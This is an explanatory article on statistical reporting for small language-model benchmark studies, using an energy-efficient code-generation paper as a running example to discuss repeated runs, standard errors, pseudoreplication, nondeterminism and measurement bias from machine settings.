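# Statistical Reporting for Small Benchmark Studies of Model Outputs: Repeated Runs, Timing and Best-per-Column Tables

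## A small benchmark study and the claims its table makes

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks, such as programming exercises or exam questions, on which researchers run several models and score the outputs. Many benchmark studies are small. They compare a few models using a few differently worded instructions, measure how often the outputs are correct, how fast they run or how much energy they use, and print a table with the best value in each column in bold. Statistical reporting shows how different the numbers might have been if the researchers had repeated some or all of the work. Without it, readers cannot tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance.

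Studies like this are common in research on the energy use of AI-written code. Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 of them in *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models*. Fifteen report the number of runs, which ranges from 3 to 50 and is most often ten. Some cover only three to six programming problems.

S2 Group (2025), a software research group in Amsterdam, announced one of the 18, which covers nine problems, six models, four prompting techniques and three machines. Repeated runs are becoming more common in code benchmarks, but *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) found that a significant fraction still don't use them.

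### Four models, four prompts, 150 problems

In *Toward Green Code*, Ashraf, Danish and Sattar (2025) tested whether the wording of a prompt can lead small language models to write code that uses less energy. Their design is typical of the field and in some respects careful. They randomly selected 150 programming problems from LeetCode, a website of coding exercises, with 50 each rated easy, medium and hard. For each problem, they used the Python solution with the most up-votes from LeetCode users as the human-written baseline. Every prompt included this solution and asked for a more energy-efficient version.

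The four models were StableCode-3B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, CodeLlama-7B and Phi-3-Mini-4K, all open and with a few billion parameters. The zero-shot prompt was only a request for optimized code. The role prompt described the model as a senior software engineer with ten years of experience. The few-shot prompt included examples of code before and after optimization, and the chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt included a strategy for the model to apply, written by the much larger GPT-5.

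A task is one problem in the benchmark, here one LeetCode exercise. A prompt is the wording or template used to present a task to the model. A generation is one model output for one task under one prompt, and an execution is one timed run of a generated program. Ashraf and colleagues used 150 tasks, four prompts and four models, with one generation per combination, which produced 2,400 programs. They executed each program ten times on a rented cloud machine, with a five-second cooling interval between executions, for a total of 24,000 executions. They measured runtime with Python's built-in timer and estimated energy use with CodeCarbon, a software library that tracks processor activity.

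The table below shows averages over all 150 tasks. Energy is in milliwatt-hours (mWh), and the paper gives runtime in milliseconds. Bold marks the lowest value in each column. The original table also has memory columns.

| Model | CoT runtime | CoT energy | Few-shot runtime | Few-shot energy | Zero-shot runtime | Zero-shot energy | Role runtime | Role energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
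| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.00584 | **1.7112** | 0.00617 | **1.7121** | 0.00603 | **1.7115** | 0.00603 | **1.7114** |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.00595 | 1.7131 | **0.00592** | 1.7144 | 0.00608 | 1.7124 | 0.00607 | 1.7123 |
| StableCode-3B | **0.00567** | 1.7113 | 0.00610 | 1.7133 | 0.00616 | 1.7137 | 0.00616 | 1.7137 |
| Phi-3-Mini-4K | 0.00656 | 1.7145 | 0.00613 | 1.7139 | **0.00553** | 1.7127 | **0.00594** | 1.7131 |
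| Human baseline | 0.00606 | 1.7122 | 0.00606 | 1.7122 | 0.00606 | 1.7122 | 0.00606 | 1.7122 |

Qwen2.5-Coder has the lowest value in all four energy columns. Its best figure, 1.7112 mWh under chain-of-thought, is 0.0010 mWh (0.06%) below the human baseline. Under few-shot prompting, it is 0.0001 mWh below the baseline, one unit in the last printed digit. The difference between the lowest and highest energy values is about 0.2% of the baseline. Runtimes differ more, with the fastest average about 9% below the baseline and the slowest 8% above it.

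The paper concludes from these numbers that all the models "consume nearly the same amount of energy", which is hard to reconcile with its other conclusion, that chain-of-thought prompting "consistently reduced energy use for Qwen2.5-Coder and StableCode-3B". Its introduction extends the second claim to the various difficulty levels, but the paper's breakdown by difficulty does not support this. On hard problems Qwen2.5-Coder's chain-of-thought programs averaged 1.7125 mWh against a baseline of 1.7115, and on easy problems StableCode's averaged 1.7124 against 1.7114. Phi-3-Mini, which according to the paper fails to beat the baseline under any prompt, averaged 1.7100 mWh on easy problems with the zero-shot prompt, the second-lowest of the models' 48 energy averages.

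The paper gives no measure of spread. According to its limitations section, system fluctuations may have caused small variations in the results, but readers can't tell whether the 0.06% difference is larger than those variations. The review by Ali and colleagues, which shares an author with the study, nonetheless lists the chain-of-thought savings among its results. *Improving the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs through Effective Prompting* (Rekhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also cites the savings and reuses the role prompt in a much larger experiment.

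### Spread, error and intervals

Suppose five runs of a program take 9, 9, 10, 11 and 11 milliseconds, for a mean of 10. The standard deviation is the typical distance of a single measurement from that mean. The squared distances (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) add up to 4. Dividing by one less than the number of measurements and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1 millisecond. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, here 10%. Because it is a percentage, it can be used to compare the variation of a program that takes milliseconds with that of one that takes minutes.

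The standard error is how far the mean of five runs typically falls from the mean of an endless series of runs. For independent measurements, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of measurements, so here it is 1/√5, or about 0.45 milliseconds. With 100 runs of the same program, the standard deviation would stay near 1 millisecond and the standard error would drop to 0.1.

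A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of the cases in which someone applies it. With many measurements it reaches about two standard errors to either side of the mean. With five it has to reach 2.78, because five values give only a rough idea of the spread, and the interval runs from 8.8 to 11.2 milliseconds. (The calculation assumes that measurements scatter in roughly the bell shape of a normal distribution, which timings often do not.)

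Researchers confuse the standard deviation with the standard error often enough that *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* devotes a section to the mistake. A plot of the mean plus or minus one standard error can be mistaken for a plot of the data's spread, but it shows a weak confidence interval, with a level of 68% for large samples and only 58% for three measurements. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, also distinguishes the standard deviation, which reflects dispersion in the data, from the standard error, which reflects the precision of the mean.

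For language models the two quantities are useful for different purposes. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, a proposed reporting standard for software engineering, calls them stability and estimation uncertainty, and illustrates them with three invented models, each run 100 times on a set of programming problems. On the first run model A solves 66% of the problems, and B and C about 42% each. Over 100 runs A averages only 33%, against 53% for B and 54% for C, so someone who ran each model only once would have picked the worst one. B and C have nearly the same mean, but C's standard deviation is 0.344 and B's is 0.175. That difference matters to someone who will run the model only once. C's larger spread also makes its mean less certain. The 95% interval is 0.473 to 0.607 for C and 0.495 to 0.563 for B, so the data do not show which is better on average.

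### These tasks, or tasks of this kind

Researchers have to decide what a benchmark score is meant to estimate before they can compute an interval for it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two targets. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on only the tasks in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the tasks that could have been included, of which the benchmark's tasks are a sample.

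The choice changes the width of the interval, sometimes by a lot. Suppose a model solves half of 100 tasks, its chance of success varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.4, and repeated generations on a single task vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. If only these 100 tasks matter, the variation between generations is the only source of error, and with one generation per task the standard error is 0.3/√100, or 3 percentage points. If the tasks are a sample from a wider population, the variation between tasks adds error too, and the standard error is √(0.4² + 0.3²)/√100, or 5 points. With nine generations per task, the first standard error falls to 1 point, but the second falls only to 4.1. Reducing the second below 4 points requires more tasks, however many generations the researchers make.

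*L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, states its target. It treats its 1,000 tasks as a draw from a hypothetical larger population, scores each over three runs, and splits the standard error into between-task and within-task parts. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, the choice of target can also affect comparisons, since some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The report adds that the familiar formula, the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks, suits generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for accuracy on the fixed benchmark.

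Ashraf and colleagues do not name a target, but their conclusions are about the wider one. They drew their problems at random and advise developers on which prompts to use with which models, and those developers will be working on problems other than the 150 exercises. Across these exercises, Qwen2.5-Coder's chain-of-thought programs used an average of 0.0010 mWh less energy than the human ones. For that saving to be at least two standard errors, the standard deviation of the 150 per-task differences could be at most about 0.006 mWh, a third of one percent of a typical reading. The differences may have been that consistent, but the paper does not report the measurements needed to check.

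### What "best" contains

A reader who takes the bold 1.7112 to mean that Qwen2.5-Coder is the best of these models under chain-of-thought prompting accepts several claims at once:

- The instruments measured what the column heading names.
- The gap is larger than the scatter from one execution to the next.
- New generations from the same models would show it too.
- So would other tasks of the same kind.
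- So would other wordings of the chain-of-thought prompt.
- Qwen2.5-Coder came out lowest because its programs use less energy, and not just because some row had to.

These can fail separately, and there are already reasons to worry about the first. The energy figures, divided by the runtimes, imply an implausibly high power draw. An earlier paper by the same group, *Energy-Aware Code Generation with LLMs* (Ashraf, Danish and colleagues, 2025), also measured human-written LeetCode solutions. It used the same type of cloud machine, the same energy library, ten executions and five-second pauses, and reported 1.453 to 1.456 mWh. The baseline in the later study is about 18% higher. Both studies drew their problems at random, so different problems may explain part of this gap, but the gap is about 260 times the saving that the later study reports. The earlier study also tested whether each program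 was correct, and found that Qwen2.5-Coder's programs were correct in 106 of 150 cases. The later study reports no correctness results, so its averages may include programs that use little energy because they do not solve the problem.

The breakdown by difficulty happens to provide a check on scatter in the energy measurements. Qwen2.5-Coder's zero-shot and role programs have the same average memory use, to two decimals, in all three difficulty categories. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two prompts mostly produced the same code. Yet their average energy use differs by 0.0015 mWh on medium problems, which is more than the headline saving, and by 0.0012 mWh in the opposite direction on hard problems. Over all 150 tasks these differences nearly cancel, leaving 0.0001 mWh. Three categories are too few to show how often such differences would cancel.

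The claims about new generations, tasks and wordings all depend on how far a result carries over to other conditions that the researcher would have considered equally acceptable. Psychometricians study this with generalizability theory, which *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies to language models that grade text. The method also estimates how much prompts, models and runs each contribute to the variation in scores, which requires more than one prompt, model and run. Ashraf and colleagues have a single generation per combination, so they cannot separate a model's typical output from chance variation between generations. Rekhi and colleagues can, because they collected ten generations per problem for each model and single-turn prompt. The running example also has only one version of each prompting technique, so "chain-of-thought" in its conclusions means one particular template.

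The remaining possibility is luck. If all four models had returned the human solution unchanged, the 16 energy averages would still have differed a little from the baseline and from each other, and the table would still have had its bold numbers. The paper also plots each model's lowest energy across the four prompts against the baseline, which favors the models because each has four chances at a low number while the human code has only one.

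## What counts as a repetition

Ashraf and colleagues timed 24,000 executions of 2,400 programs written for 150 tasks. Running a program again gives new information about the machine and the timer, but not about what the model would write on a second attempt or how it would do on other tasks. The study's effective sample size therefore depends on the question it is used to answer.

### Repetition levels

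A repetition level is a point from which researchers can repeat an experiment. For generated code, the levels from lowest to highest are execution, generation, prompt, task and model. Repeating at one level means redoing the levels below it. For example, a new generation is a new program, which needs its own executions, and a new task needs its own generations.

The idea comes from the measurement of ordinary software. Kalibera and Jones (2013), in *Rigorous Benchmarking in Reasonable Time*, studied programs that researchers can recompile, restart, or run for another iteration. They distinguish three kinds of variables that affect a measurement. The experimenter sets controlled variables, such as the compiler options, to learn their effect. Random variables, such as the timing of hardware interrupts, change often during the experiment, and only their statistical properties matter. Uncontrolled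 variables stay fixed for most or all of the experiment, although nobody chose their values, and they cause bias if they affect the results. The experimenter should find these and make them either controlled or random. For example, the order in which a compiler joins the parts of a program can change its speed, and shuffling that order between builds turns the bias into random variation that the experimenter can measure.

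In a benchmark study of language models, the model and the prompt are controlled variables, and the sampled tokens are random. The machine is uncontrolled if the whole study runs on one. The quality of the program a model happens to write can be either random or uncontrolled, depending on the design. If researchers generate one program for one task and time it 50 times, an unusually good or bad program biases the result. If they generate one program for each of 150 tasks, these chance differences mostly average out.

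Kalibera and Jones's main rule is that researchers must repeat an experiment at least at the highest level that has random variation. Repeating at lower levels is optional, and its only benefit is saving time. For example, they started lusearch9, a program from the DaCapo suite of Java benchmarks, 30 times and measured 40 iterations after each start. Iterations within one start varied by about 3%, but the averages of different starts varied by 30%. Someone who started the program once and averaged 40 iterations would calculate a standard error of about 0.5%, even though that average is typically off by 30%.

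By this rule, Ashraf and colleagues' design is better than it looks. If the target is performance on tasks of this kind, the highest random level is the task, and they have 150 tasks. They could have calculated a valid standard error from the 150 task averages, and it would have included the variation between generations as well as between executions. If the target is performance on exactly these 150 tasks, the highest random level is the generation, and they have only one per task.

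### Pseudoreplication

Pseudoreplication means counting repeated measurements of the same thing as if they were independent cases. Each average in the running example is computed from 1,500 executions of 150 programs. If most of the variation is between tasks, dividing the standard deviation by √1,500 instead of √150 makes the standard error about three times too small.

The same mistake can occur in a significance test. Cappendijk, de Reus and Oprescu (2024), in *An exploration of prompting LLMs to generate energy-efficient code*, tested five models on three LeetCode problems, with a plain prompt and three prompts meant to save energy. They measured the energy use of each resulting program 50 times, then compared programs with a test that treated the 50 measurements as 50 cases. That many measurements can show that one program used more energy than another on their laptop, but not that one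 prompt leads to more efficient programs than another, because that question has only three cases per model, one for each problem. They checked whether repeated generations gave different code and found that they did not. They also concluded that no prompt consistently saved energy across the problems, rather than claiming that one prompt was better in general.

Their results also show that executing a program 50 times does little to protect against an error that affects all 50 executions. In ten comparisons, a similarity checker rated the two programs 100% alike in structure. Four of these pairs still differed by 3% to 5% in average energy use, although their runtimes differed by less than half a percent. The most likely explanation is that something about the machine changed between the two batches of measurements. If a test counts every execution as an independent case, such a change can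 easily look like an effect of the prompt.

### The error of an average

A single measurement can be written as a sum: the model's overall mean, plus a deviation for the task, plus a deviation for the generation, plus a deviation for the execution. Suppose a study has T tasks, G generations per task and E executions per generation. Its average then contains T separate task deviations, TG generation deviations and TGE execution deviations. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and averaging n independent deviations divides their variance by n. The variance of the model's average is therefore

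between-task variance / T + between-generation variance / (TG) + between-execution variance / (TGE).

The standard error is the square root of this sum. More executions reduce only the last term, more generations reduce the last two, and more tasks reduce all three. For the fixed set of tasks, the first term drops out.

Suppose that runtimes, as a percentage of the human solution's runtime, have a standard deviation of 30 points between tasks, 20 between generations for the same task, and 5 between executions of the same program. These values are invented. For 150 tasks, the formula gives the following standard errors, in the same percentage points:

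| Design, per task | Total executions | Standard error for tasks of this kind | Standard error for these 150 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 generation, 1 execution | 150 | 2.97% | 1.68% |
| 1 generation, 10 executions | 1,500 | 2.95% | 1.64% |
| 5 generations, 2 executions each | 1,500 | 2.56% | 0.74% |
| 10 generations, 1 execution each | 1,500 | 2.51% | 0.53% |

The second row is the design of the running example. Under these assumptions, nine extra executions per program barely reduce the standard error for either target. Spreading the same ten measurements over five generations cuts the standard error for the fixed tasks by more than half. It helps less for the wider target, because the choice of tasks would still contribute a standard error of 2.45% even with unlimited generations. Doubling the number of tasks to 300, with one generation and one execution each, would give a standard error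 of 2.10% for the wider target with only 300 executions.

The ranking of these designs depends on the three standard deviations. If executions varied by 50% instead of 5%, repeating them would be worthwhile. How many executions to time is a separate question. A generation also costs more than an execution when the model is expensive and the program takes microseconds. But a study with one generation per task can't estimate the second term, so it can't show whether its ten executions were worthwhile.

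### How much repeated generations can buy

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured these variances for correctness. They gave 16 models the 100 most recent free LeetCode problems, using a detailed prompt and a minimal one, and collected five solutions from each model for every problem and prompt. They excluded one problem because a provider returned no response for it in one configuration, leaving 99 problems and 15,840 solutions. LeetCode's judge marked each solution as accepted or not.

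Because the outcome is pass or fail, the variance has a simple form. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its attempts at that problem have variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the model always or never succeeds. The average of this over all problems is the within-task variance. The between-task variance is the spread of p from problem to problem. With N problems and R runs, the variance of the score is

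(between-task variance + within-task variance / R) / N,

which is the earlier formula without the execution level.

GPT-4.1 with the detailed prompt solved 59.6% of the problems, with a between-task variance of 0.188 and a within-task variance of 0.055. The standard error is 4.95 percentage points with one run per problem, 4.49 with five runs, and 4.36 with an unlimited number. Zhou and colleagues define the variance ceiling as the ratio of the estimate's variance with one run to its variance with unlimited runs. It equals 1 + within-task variance / between-task variance, which is 1.29 here. Across 14 models, the median ceiling was 1.34, with a range of 1.05 to 1.71. They left two models out of these summaries because of inconsistent settings. Since the width of an interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, repetition would narrow the interval by at most 14% for the median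 model and about 23% for the model with the highest ceiling. Repetition helps little because most problems were so easy or so hard for a given model that its results varied little between runs. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems.

Treating the study's 99 × 5 = 495 runs as 495 independent trials is pseudoreplication, and it would give the leaderboard the wrong confidence intervals. For GPT-4.1, this pooled analysis gives a 95% interval 8.6 points wide. The correct width is 18.2 points for new problems of this kind and 4.1 points for these 99 problems. Across the models, the pooled interval was typically about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and twice as wide as it should have been for these 99. When Zhou and colleagues simulated data resembling three of their models, pooled 95% intervals contained the wider population's mean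 only 60% to 72% of the time.

With correct intervals for the wider target, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbors on their leaderboard, including the top three models from each other. The three pairs they could separate were at least 6.9 points apart, and the widest unresolved gap was 5.5 points, which is larger than many published improvements.

Whether to pay for repetition also depends on what a new problem costs. If a verified problem costs c_p and a generation costs c_g, then a budget B buys B / (c_p + R·c_g) problems with R runs each. Minimizing the variance under this constraint gives

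R* = √(within-task variance × c_p / (between-task variance × c_g)).

Kalibera and Jones had derived the same expression for software timing, with different levels and resource requirements. If adding a problem takes no resources beyond the runs themselves, one run per problem is best. At the variances Zhou and colleagues measured, repetition becomes worthwhile once adding a problem takes more resources than about 3.5 generations, and five runs are optimal when it takes as much as about 88. The exact number of runs matters little, because even if adding a problem took ten times that much, five runs would give intervals only 1.3% wider than the optimal number would.

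They conclude that the best reason to repeat runs on a benchmark like theirs is to learn how large the two variances are, since a single run per problem can't separate them. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, and then adding more problems. Such a pilot gives only a rough estimate. In their tests, two or three runs on half the problems predicted the ceiling on the other half with an average error of about 0.2 to 0.3, which is large given that the typical ceiling is only 0.34 above its minimum of 1.

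The 14% figure comes from one benchmark and one sampling temperature, 0.3. Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one, and Zhou and colleagues note that studies of repeated attempts commonly use 0.6 to 1.0. A higher temperature, or more problems of middling difficulty, would likely raise the ceiling. The results concern correctness, and the energy use or runtime of generated programs may not divide up the same way.

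### Studies that find more variation

Other research suggests that repetition matters much more. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems at temperature 0.7. They compared single-run rankings with the ranking from all three runs combined, and in 10 of 12 cases at least one pair of models swapped places. They call single-run leaderboards brittle and recommend at least two runs.

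This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the reference ranking comes from the same three runs, so averaging all three cannot produce any swaps. Eight models also form 28 pairs, and one swap between two nearly equal models is enough to count a ranking as unstable. The three-run order of such a pair may be no more correct than the single-run order.

The variance figures are also closer to those of Zhou and colleagues than the headline suggests. On average, 68% of the variance in Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues' data lay between problems. The variance ceiling is one divided by this share (the intraclass correlation), or about 1.5, so unlimited repetition would narrow intervals by at most 18%. They report that going from one run to three reduced the standard error by only 5%, which they describe as roughly the behavior of independent runs. But averaging three independent runs should have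 reduced run-to-run error by 42%, so the smaller drop makes more sense if most of the error comes from the choice of problems.

Repeated runs are more useful when the goal is to compare two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, studied paired comparisons, which use the difference between two models' results on each task. Models of similar ability tend to find the same tasks hard, so much of the between-task variance cancels in the difference. The random variation in each model's generations does not cancel, and usually becomes the larger part of the error. For HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest difference an unpaired comparison with one generation per problem can detect is about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over many generations reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to 2 to 4.

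So the ceiling that Zhou and colleagues measured applies to one model's score, and repetition can do more for a difference between two models. Temperature also explains some of the contrast. On one code benchmark, Wang found that between-task variance dominated the paired comparisons at temperature 0.2, while generation variance dominated at 0.8. But Zhou and colleagues paired their models and averaged five runs, and still could not separate most neighboring models with 99 problems. The largest gains come when two models are very similar, such as two versions from the same training process. All of Wang's data concern correctness, so the size of the gain for runtime or energy is unknown.

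Agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools, often vary more from run to run than models that answer once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two software frameworks on 500 software-repair tasks, ten times per configuration. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An improvement of two or three points reported from a single run could therefore be luck, even for someone who cares only about these 500 tasks.

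Their figures also allow a rough comparison with the variance ceiling. One of their agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. For pass-or-fail tasks, this means about half the variance is within tasks, which implies a ceiling near 2. The agent's five-attempt results are consistent with this, since it would give the same result every time on only about 63% of the tasks, compared with 80% for the average model in Zhou and colleagues' study. A stronger agent that solved 63.5% has a ceiling of about 1.35, so being an agent does not by itself make repetition valuable.

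Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. The calculation includes only variation between runs on the same tasks, so an improvement detected this way could still disappear on another 500 tasks.

Smaller agent studies differ in how much results vary between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense-report task in one run and 0.10 in another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 42% of its agent configurations finished the task in some runs but not in others. But an agent in *cua-speedrun* (2026) got full credit on 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs and on six tasks in none, so the result depended on the run for only two tasks. A short pilot is the only way to know how much results vary on a given benchmark.

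Repeating generations also doesn't measure variation at higher levels, such as the choice of language model. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, with three generations per configuration. Their system scored 0.060 higher on correctness than a simpler one on a two-point scale, with an interval from −0.080 to +0.200. When they replaced the underlying language model with one from another family, the estimated difference became −0.118. More generations from the first model would have narrowed the interval but would not have revealed this change.

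### Variation at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the same prompt often gives different outputs across runs, even though the model always picks the most probable next token. One generation per task therefore may not capture everything the model can do at that setting.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 in ordinary computer arithmetic, while subtracting first gives 1. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that rounding alone doesn't fully explain the variation, because the same calculation in the same order gives the same result every time. The order changes because servers process several users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the software splits up the sums. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating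 Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the varying load on a server is the main reason that its outputs vary. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the small rounding errors matter when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. One different token then changes the context for every token after it.

The effect of batching on the output can be large or absent. *The Unseen Variable* describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 outputs for one prompt at temperature zero and got 80 different ones. With software that makes the calculation independent of the batch, all 1,000 were identical. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a single prompt gave the same output alone, in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests, but in a batch of eight copies the output changed from the 58th token on.

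Such small changes have many chances to grow when the model runs as an agent. Bjarnason and colleagues repeated their experiment at temperature zero and found no less variation between runs than at the usual settings. In one case, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens and then phrased a thought slightly differently. That led one run to search a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the second solved the task. Temperature zero also lowered one agent's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a researcher who chooses this setting to remove noise may measure a worse system than the one people use.

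Variation at temperature zero may not be random in Kalibera and Jones's sense. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) found that only 100 of 180 pairs of repeated outputs at temperature zero were identical. Yet when a separate set of 80 tasks was rerun from the start, all 80 came out exactly as before, even with different driver software. The paper suggests that the output may depend on where in a run the model receives a prompt. If so, position is an uncontrolled variable, and rerunning the same script would give perfect agreement without revealing that a different task order would have changed the results.

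Software can remove the dependence on batches, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this slows a model down by about 34% on average. The software lets other researchers reproduce an output exactly, which helps with finding errors. Being reproducible doesn't make that output typical of the model, and a study that fixes one output per task still has only one generation per task.

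## Controlled environments and biases that repetition leaves in place

Repetition averages out noise, the part of a measurement error that changes from one repetition to the next. It does not reduce bias, an error that pushes all measurements the same way. If n independent measurements have standard deviation σ and bias b, the typical error of their average is

√(b² + σ²/n).

More measurements shrink only the second term.

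Suppose two programs are equally fast, but something about the machine slows one of them by 3%, and each program's timings have a standard deviation of 5%. With ten executions of each program, a typical 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.7% to 7.7%, so the researcher can't tell which program is faster. With 1,000 executions of each, it runs from 2.6% to 3.4%, so the researcher wrongly concludes that one program is faster.

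A bias distorts a comparison mainly when it affects the programs differently. A clock that runs 3% slow, for example, misstates both programs' runtimes by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

### Memory layout

In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) looked for such biases in a routine test of whether the compiler gcc produces faster programs at optimization level O3 than at the lower level O2. They compiled 12 programs from SPEC CPU2006, a standard benchmark suite, at both levels and divided the O2 runtime by the O3 runtime to get the speedup. They used the suite's smaller "training" inputs to save time.

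They then varied two details that should not affect the answer. One was the link order, the order in which the compiler's tools join the parts of a program. They tried 33 orders: default, alphabetical and 31 random. The other was the size of the Unix environment, a block of text settings that the operating system passes to every program. They enlarged it in steps of 63 bytes by lengthening a setting the programs did not use. They ran each version five times in each setup.

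O3 appeared to make one program, perlbench, anywhere from 7% slower to 8% faster depending on the link order. Another program, lbm, ranged from a 12% slowdown to a 9% speedup depending on the environment size. Link order changed whether O3 appeared to speed up or slow down five of the 12 programs, and environment size did so for four. Most effects were smaller. On the newer of the two machines, the median program's speedup varied by 2 percentage points across link orders and 1 point across environment sizes. On the older machine, it varied by 8 and 4 points.

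The confidence intervals within each setup were narrow. Someone who repeated the measurement many times in one setup would have got the same answer every time, with no sign that another setup would have given the opposite one.

The environment matters because the operating system loads it into memory before the call stack, where a program keeps its local variables. A larger environment shifts these variables to different addresses, which changes how they line up with the processor's caches and buffers. Mytkowicz and colleagues tested this explanation by forcing the stack to start at the same address. The effect disappeared in every program except perlbench, which copies the environment into another area of memory.

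Using many programs did not solve the problem. Across 66 setups, the average speedup of the whole suite still varied by 7%. Randomizing the setup worked better. For perlbench, 22 link orders were combined with 22 environment sizes, and each of the 484 combinations was run three times. This gave an estimated speedup of 0.7%, plus or minus 0.3 points. The estimated effect of O3 was therefore about a tenth of what a single unrepresentative setup could have shown.

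Kalibera and Jones repeated the link-order experiment and confirmed the effect for training inputs, where shuffling the link order raised one program's runtime variation from 1% to 4%. They then ran 30 randomized builds of each program on the full-size inputs that the suite prescribes for real benchmarking. The variation was at most 1.7%, and below 1% for 10 of the 12 programs. They conclude that layout matters less than earlier work had suggested.

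The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they measure spread differently. Kalibera and Jones report standard deviations, while Mytkowicz and colleagues report the range from the lowest result to the highest. For 30 normally distributed values, the range is about four standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 1.7% implies a gap of roughly 7% between the fastest and slowest builds. The median program's 2-point range on the newer machine corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a point. Layout effects are small for most programs and large for a few, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

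Randomizing the layout can also change the average. At full size, two programs were consistently slower with shuffled layouts than with the default one, by 3.3% and 6.8%. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to measure a program's speed with a typical layout or with the one the compiler happens to produce.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to generated Python code. The same interpreter runs all the programs, so link order cannot favor one of them, but memory addresses can still matter. The reassuring results for full-size inputs come from programs that run for minutes, while most LeetCode solutions finish in milliseconds. Some Linux systems randomize the start of the stack for security. Mytkowicz and colleagues turned this off to make their runs repeatable, but a benchmark study is probably better off leaving it on, because each execution gets a new stack address and repetition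 can average out part of the effect.

### Machine settings

Researchers can remove some other sources of variation by configuring the machine. Ournani, Belgaid and colleagues, in *Taming Energy Consumption Variations in Systems Benchmarking* (2020), tested common advice for doing this in more than 1,000 experiments on over 100 servers. They mostly ran three scientific computing programs, 100 times per experiment, with one process, half of the machine busy, or all of it busy. For each setting, they compared the standard deviation of the processor's energy readings.

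| Change | Effect on the spread of energy readings | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Idle states off, one process | About 5 times smaller | About 50% more energy |
| Idle states off, machine half or fully busy | No clear effect | |
| All work on one of two processor chips, machine half busy | 4–5 times smaller than with an even split, up to 30 times smaller than with the worst placement | About 10% more energy than with an even split |
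| Turbo mode off | No consistent effect | Two processor types tested |
| Inessential system services off | Within 10% in either direction | |
| Low-power processor model | Up to 3 times smaller | Low and medium loads only |

Idle states are low-power modes that a processor core enters when it has nothing to do. A single process on a 32-core server leaves 31 cores switching in and out of these modes, and minor background activity affects when they switch. Disabling the modes reduced the standard deviation of the energy measurements from 285 to 53 millijoules, but the benefit was gone with eight processes. Disabling them therefore helps most when one program runs at a time, as in most tests of generated code.

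Disabling idle states also raised the average reading from 7,641 to 11,665 millijoules, because unused cores no longer entered low-power states. This extra energy is unrelated to the program, and it makes a given saving a smaller percentage of the total. Ournani and colleagues recommend the setting for comparing two versions of a program, but not for everyday use of a machine.

The 30-fold reduction in variation from changing the placement of work compares the steadiest arrangement with the worst. The servers had two chips with 16 cores each, and every core could run two processes at once. The steadiest arrangement put all 32 processes on one chip. The worst split them between both chips but ran two on each core it used, leaving half the cores on each chip unused. The worst arrangement also used almost five times as much energy, so relative to the average reading the reduction was closer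 to five- or sixfold. An ordinary even split, with one process per core, varied four to five times as much as the one-chip arrangement. A single-threaded program doesn't have 32 processes to place, but fixing it to one core ("pinning") still stops the operating system from moving it between chips.

The results for turbo mode, which briefly raises the clock speed above its normal level, may not hold for all processors. Ournani and colleagues cite an earlier study in which turbo mode raised the variation between processors from 1% to 16% on older Intel models. A pause of one minute between runs also made little difference in their experiments.

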